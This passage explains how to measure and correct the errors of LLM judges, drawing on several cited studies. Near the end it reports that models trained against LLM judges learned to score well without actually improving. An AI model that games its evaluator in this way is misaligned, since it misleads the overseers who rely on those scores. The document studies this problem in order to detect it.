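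$$\frac{0.7+0.7-1}{0.7+0.9-1} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 66.7\%, \qquad \frac{0.767+0.5-1}{0.5+0.9-1} = \frac{0.267}{0.4} = 66.7\%.$$

The correction works only because it uses each model's own specificity. If the evaluator saves effort by pooling equal numbers of wrong answers from the two models, both get a specificity of 0.6. The formula then returns 60% for the short-answer model and 73.3% for the long-reasoning one. The false gap is 13.3 points, twice as large as before the correction.

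*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B to MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives Gemma 3 12B's estimated lead over Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last row uses a refined version of prediction-powered inference, which is explained below.

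| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put Qwen well ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Using separate rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval, −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to show which model was better. It was so wide because the formula divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. For Gemma's biology answers, $J$ was only 0.09, so the formula magnified any error in the measured rates about elevenfold.

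Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each generator, and the difference between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. These checks clearly indicated a problem in biology. In mathematics, the difference in $J$ was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the models were practically tied. Failing to find a difference in the judge's error rates therefore doesn't justify pooling the labels.

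Human labels for several generators' outputs can also show how a judge's errors vary. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and also judged one another's feedback. A majority vote left a worst-case error of 14.8%, because the judges approved feedback too readily. Rejecting any output that at least four judges called invalid reduced this to 2.8%. A regression fitted to human labels for five generators reduced it to 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of annotation. Only six generators had human labels, so the study offers little evidence about how well the regression would work on a very different model.

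### How many labels the correction needs

The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator has only estimated the judge's error rates. With $n$ outputs that only the judge has marked, and $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong answers that people have labelled, Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

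More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. The other two depend on human labels, and halving $J$ quadruples the whole expression.

In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example has the same sensitivity and specificity as the one marking the short-answer model above, but it passes 30% of answers, the share it would pass if every answer were wrong. For the short-answer model, which is right two thirds of the time, the formula requires about 540 labels for an interval of the same width.

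An evaluator with that many labels could estimate the model's accuracy from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected judge does better. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are right. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons. For many small judges without a reference answer, specificity is far too low. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, rejected only about 10% of wrong answers in tests by Bi and colleagues.

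### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids choosing between the judge and the human labels. It starts with the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and corrects it by the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = p_{\text{all}} + (h - p_{\text{lab}}),$$

where $h$ is the human pass rate on the labelled outputs and $p_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's pass rate on those same outputs. Suppose the judge passes 76.7% of the long-reasoning model's outputs. On 200 outputs chosen at random, people pass 67% and the judge passes 76%. The estimate is 76.7 + (67 − 76) = 67.7%.

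A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than the human labels alone. The refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{lab}}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the judge. The evaluator chooses the weight that minimizes the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

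The table compares the methods on the two-model example, assuming 200 randomly chosen labelled outputs per model and a practically unlimited number of judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin on the difference between the models |
|---|---|
| Correction formula, separate error rates | ±15.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±9.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.6 points |
| PPI++ with the best weights | ±7.8 points |

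The correction formula does worst because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out how many of the labelled outputs people passed. With PPI++, adding the judge's verdicts improves the estimate as much as about 120 extra human labels would for the short-answer model, but only as much as 50 would for the long-reasoning one. These gains are modest for thousands of verdicts, and even the best method could not reliably detect a real difference of five points between these models.

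Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled outputs to be representative. Suppose the evaluator deliberately labels equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the short-answer model. On that sample the judge passes 60% and people pass 50%, so the method subtracts 10 points from the judge's 70% and gives 60% instead of 66.7%. The correction formula still gives 66.7%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the sample's mix of right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

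However, the formula assumes that the judge has one error rate for all right answers and another for all wrong answers, and these rates can easily vary with length. If a test mixes short and long outputs, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates and applying the correction separately for each length group, then averaging the results. This is sensible for reasoning traces, but each group then needs its own human-labelled right and wrong answers.

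In Fiedler's biology test, three of the four PPI++ intervals did not contain the true difference, even though the method used separate labels for each model. This may be because PPI++ gives very little weight to a judge this weak, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which questions happened to be in the labelled set.

### Whether the judge can replace a rater

An evaluator who needs only a model's average score can use a mediocre judge and correct the average for the judge's errors. Marking individual outputs requires a better judge, because correcting the average doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In that case, the evaluator needs to know whether the judge is about as good as one of the people it would replace.

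*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for comparing a judge with human annotators. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining annotators. The judge is allowed to do slightly worse, by a margin chosen in advance, because it is much cheaper. It passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the annotators.

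*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied the test, with a margin of 0.15, to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight judge chosen because the task needed many verdicts. Three graduate students each labelled 50 items. The test set aside each student in turn and compared how well that student and the judge agreed with the other two. On average, the judge matched or beat the student on 89% of items, and the student matched or beat the judge on 81%. (Ties count for both, so the figures add up to more than 100%.) The judge passed because it met the standard against two of the three students. However, the sample was small, and failing against one more student would have reversed the decision.

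The test requires the same people to label every item. This is often impractical, since crowd workers may stop after a few items and experts may have time for only a handful of long documents. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the requirement. Their version needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and pick three human labels for each.
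2. Make a second copy of the labels in which the judge's verdict replaces one of the three.
3. Measure agreement in both copies with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with more than two raters.
4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, its presence doesn't lower agreement by more than the permitted margin.

The default margin lets disagreement grow by a tenth when the judge is added. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.6, disagreement is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha must stay above 0.56 with the judge included. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that people agree too little to give the judge a standard to match.

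The evaluation covered 18 models and 20 datasets, 11 of which the older tests could not handle. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. Choosing the best of five prompts for each judge raised this to 95, but some of the extra passes may be luck, because each judge had five chances. Judges that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100 too. The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge's success on one dataset is a poor reason to skip the test on another. A pass shows only that the judge resembles a typical annotator, and it could still disagree with a minority whose view matters.

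#### When few items have more than one label

Many studies collect several human labels for only a small part of their data. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people labelled 152 items to check a judge, but only 30 were labelled by two people. On those 30, kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. The paper takes this as a sign that the errors come mainly from ambiguous items rather than a systematic failure of the judge. That may be right, but a kappa of about 0.4 on 30 items has a margin of error of at least 0.3, so the kappa between the two people could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1 to above 0.7.

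Such a small overlap can easily lead to a wrong decision. Suppose two people agree on 80% of items and the judge agrees with a person on only 70%. An evaluator estimates the judge's agreement from 152 items and the human agreement from a separate set labelled by two people, and accepts the judge if its estimated agreement is at least as high as theirs.

| Items with two human labels | Chance of accepting the worse judge |
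|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |

More labels for the judge alone would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is in the human baseline. On a fixed budget, getting a second person's label on items that already have one may help more than adding new items with one label each.

In some fields, even one expert label is hard to get. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) deals with old programming languages such as COBOL, where experts are scarce, and warns of a circular process in which unverified judges approve a model's outputs. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 healthcare studies. Thirteen of them used no human experts to validate the judge, and the median number of experts was three.

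Checks that need no human labels can narrow the choice of judge. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, screened judges for a dental hygiene coach by looking for missing scores, comparing local judges with commercial ones and testing for family bias. Two local judges, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, resembled the commercial judges on six of seven measures. DeShong and colleagues rightly treat this screening as preparation for expert review, not a substitute for it.

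The experts also have to label the outputs before they see the judge's verdicts. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see a machine's assessment first tend to approve it, even when it is wrong. Labels collected that way would make almost any judge look accurate.

### Estimating the effect of length

None of these tests shows why a judge disagrees with people. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a regression framework for investigating this, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The regression predicts each verdict from which grader gave it, which model wrote the output and features such as the output's length, so a single analysis can compare the models that wrote the outputs and examine the judge.

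For pairwise verdicts, let $P$ be the probability that a grader chooses the first output. The length model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{pair}} + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \gamma_{\text{grader}}\,(L_1 - L_2).$$

Here $\beta_{\text{pair}}$ is the effect of which two models are competing, $\beta_{\text{grader}}$ is a grader's tendency to choose the first output, and $L_1 - L_2$ is the difference in length. Each grader has its own length effect, $\gamma$.

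Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.4 per thousand tokens for the judge and 0.1 for people. If two outputs are otherwise evenly matched and one is 2,000 tokens longer, the judge chooses the longer one 69% of the time and people choose it 55% of the time. Only the difference between the two values of $\gamma$ suggests bias. Dubois and colleagues interpret a positive $\gamma$ for the judge alone as a preference for length regardless of quality, but their statistical model accounts only for which models are competing, not for the quality of each output. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, even a fair judge would have a positive $\gamma$.

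The framework is Bayesian: it combines the data with prior assumptions about how large the effects are likely to be, and gives a range of plausible values for each. It also assumes that each extra thousand tokens has the same effect on the log-odds, so an effect estimated on answers of 200 to 2,000 tokens may not hold at 10,000. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, typically with 100 graded responses. They illustrate the method but don't establish how much data a real evaluation needs. In the example above, if length differences have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, 100 pairs would estimate the difference between the two length effects with a standard error of about 0.28, almost as large as the difference of 0.3. About 350 pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.15, half the difference.

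The regression can also separate harshness from inconsistency. In one simulated example, graders appeared to disagree severely, with a Krippendorff's alpha below zero, mostly because the model judges consistently gave lower scores than people did. Alpha rose substantially once the analysis removed each grader's average tendency. An evaluator can adjust for a judge that always scores two points too low, but not for one whose errors are unpredictable.

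For right-or-wrong verdicts, a similar regression could include the human label and let the effect of length differ between right and wrong answers. This would test whether the judge is more likely to pass a wrong answer the longer it is, the error that creates the false gap in the two-model example.

### RAND's comparison with experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared model judges' scores with experts' scores on four tasks: school essays, responses to harmful requests, written biology answers, and records of AI agents ordering DNA through a company's software, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. The study measured error as the average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale. An error of 13% on a scale from 1 to 6 is about two thirds of a point.

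The table shows the results with the simplest method, a single prompt containing the experts' rubric.

| Grader | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.9% | 14.6% | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | – | – | – | 12.9% |
| Prometheus 2 (7 billion parameters) | 28.6% | – | – | – |
| Prometheus 1 (13 billion parameters) | – | 34.6% | – | – |
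| People without expertise | 15.9% | – | 18.7% | – |

Only the two Prometheus judges are known to be small, and their errors were roughly 2 to 3.5 times as large as the commercial models' on the same tasks. They are specialised judges, but Dev and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the old models they were built on, so newer small models may do much better. Prometheus could not judge the DNA-ordering records because it accepts only 4,096 tokens.

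More elaborate prompts generally did not help, and some made the judging much worse. On the DNA-ordering records, automatic prompt optimisation left four models with exactly the same error, 18.8%, most likely because they all gave every record the same score. If so, a judge could reach 18.8% without reading the records, and GPT-4.1 nano's 12.9% is less impressive than it seems. There is some evidence that cheaper judges do better when they check rubric items one at a time. On the biology answers, this lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly.

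Dev and colleagues recommend using model judges to replace or assist nonexpert graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. They acknowledge that their human comparison is small, with three people per task. On the biology answers, GPT-4.1's error was 5.3 points lower than the nonexperts' average. In the analysis that accounted for differences between graders, it was only 1.5 points lower, and the difference was not significant. That analysis seems to compare the judge with one of the better nonexperts instead of the average one. GPT-4.1 was therefore clearly better than the average of these three people but may have been no better than the best of them.

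Beating nonexperts doesn't show that a judge can replace experts. Showing that would require comparing the judge's errors with the differences between experts, but only one expert scored each DNA-ordering record. The errors in the table are also averages over all the generators (24 for the harmful requests). A judge with a low average error could still score some generators too high and others too low, and so rank them wrongly.

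### When a validation expires

Human labels validate a judge only for the generators, questions and prompt that produced the labelled outputs. If a developer replaced the short-answer model with the long-reasoning one, the score would rise from 70% to 76.7% with no improvement in accuracy, and correcting it with the old specificity of 0.7 would give 77.8%. This can happen even if the judge stays the same. A fine-tuned judge may also lose accuracy when its training responses came from weaker generators.

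Detecting such a change requires new labels, mostly on wrong answers. With 100 wrong answers from each generator, an evaluator would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 70% to 50%. If a third of the outputs are wrong, that means labelling about 300 outputs per generator. These need to include outputs that the judge rejected as well as those it passed, because specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

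Training a generator to earn high scores from a judge threatens the judge's reliability more than an ordinary change of generator does, because the training rewards any error in the generator's favour. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that models trained against LLM judges learned to score well without being better. A judge's agreement with people before such training is therefore no evidence about its agreement afterwards. People need to label a fresh sample of the trained model's outputs. Using a different judge for the final evaluation protects only partly against the problem, because judges share many errors.
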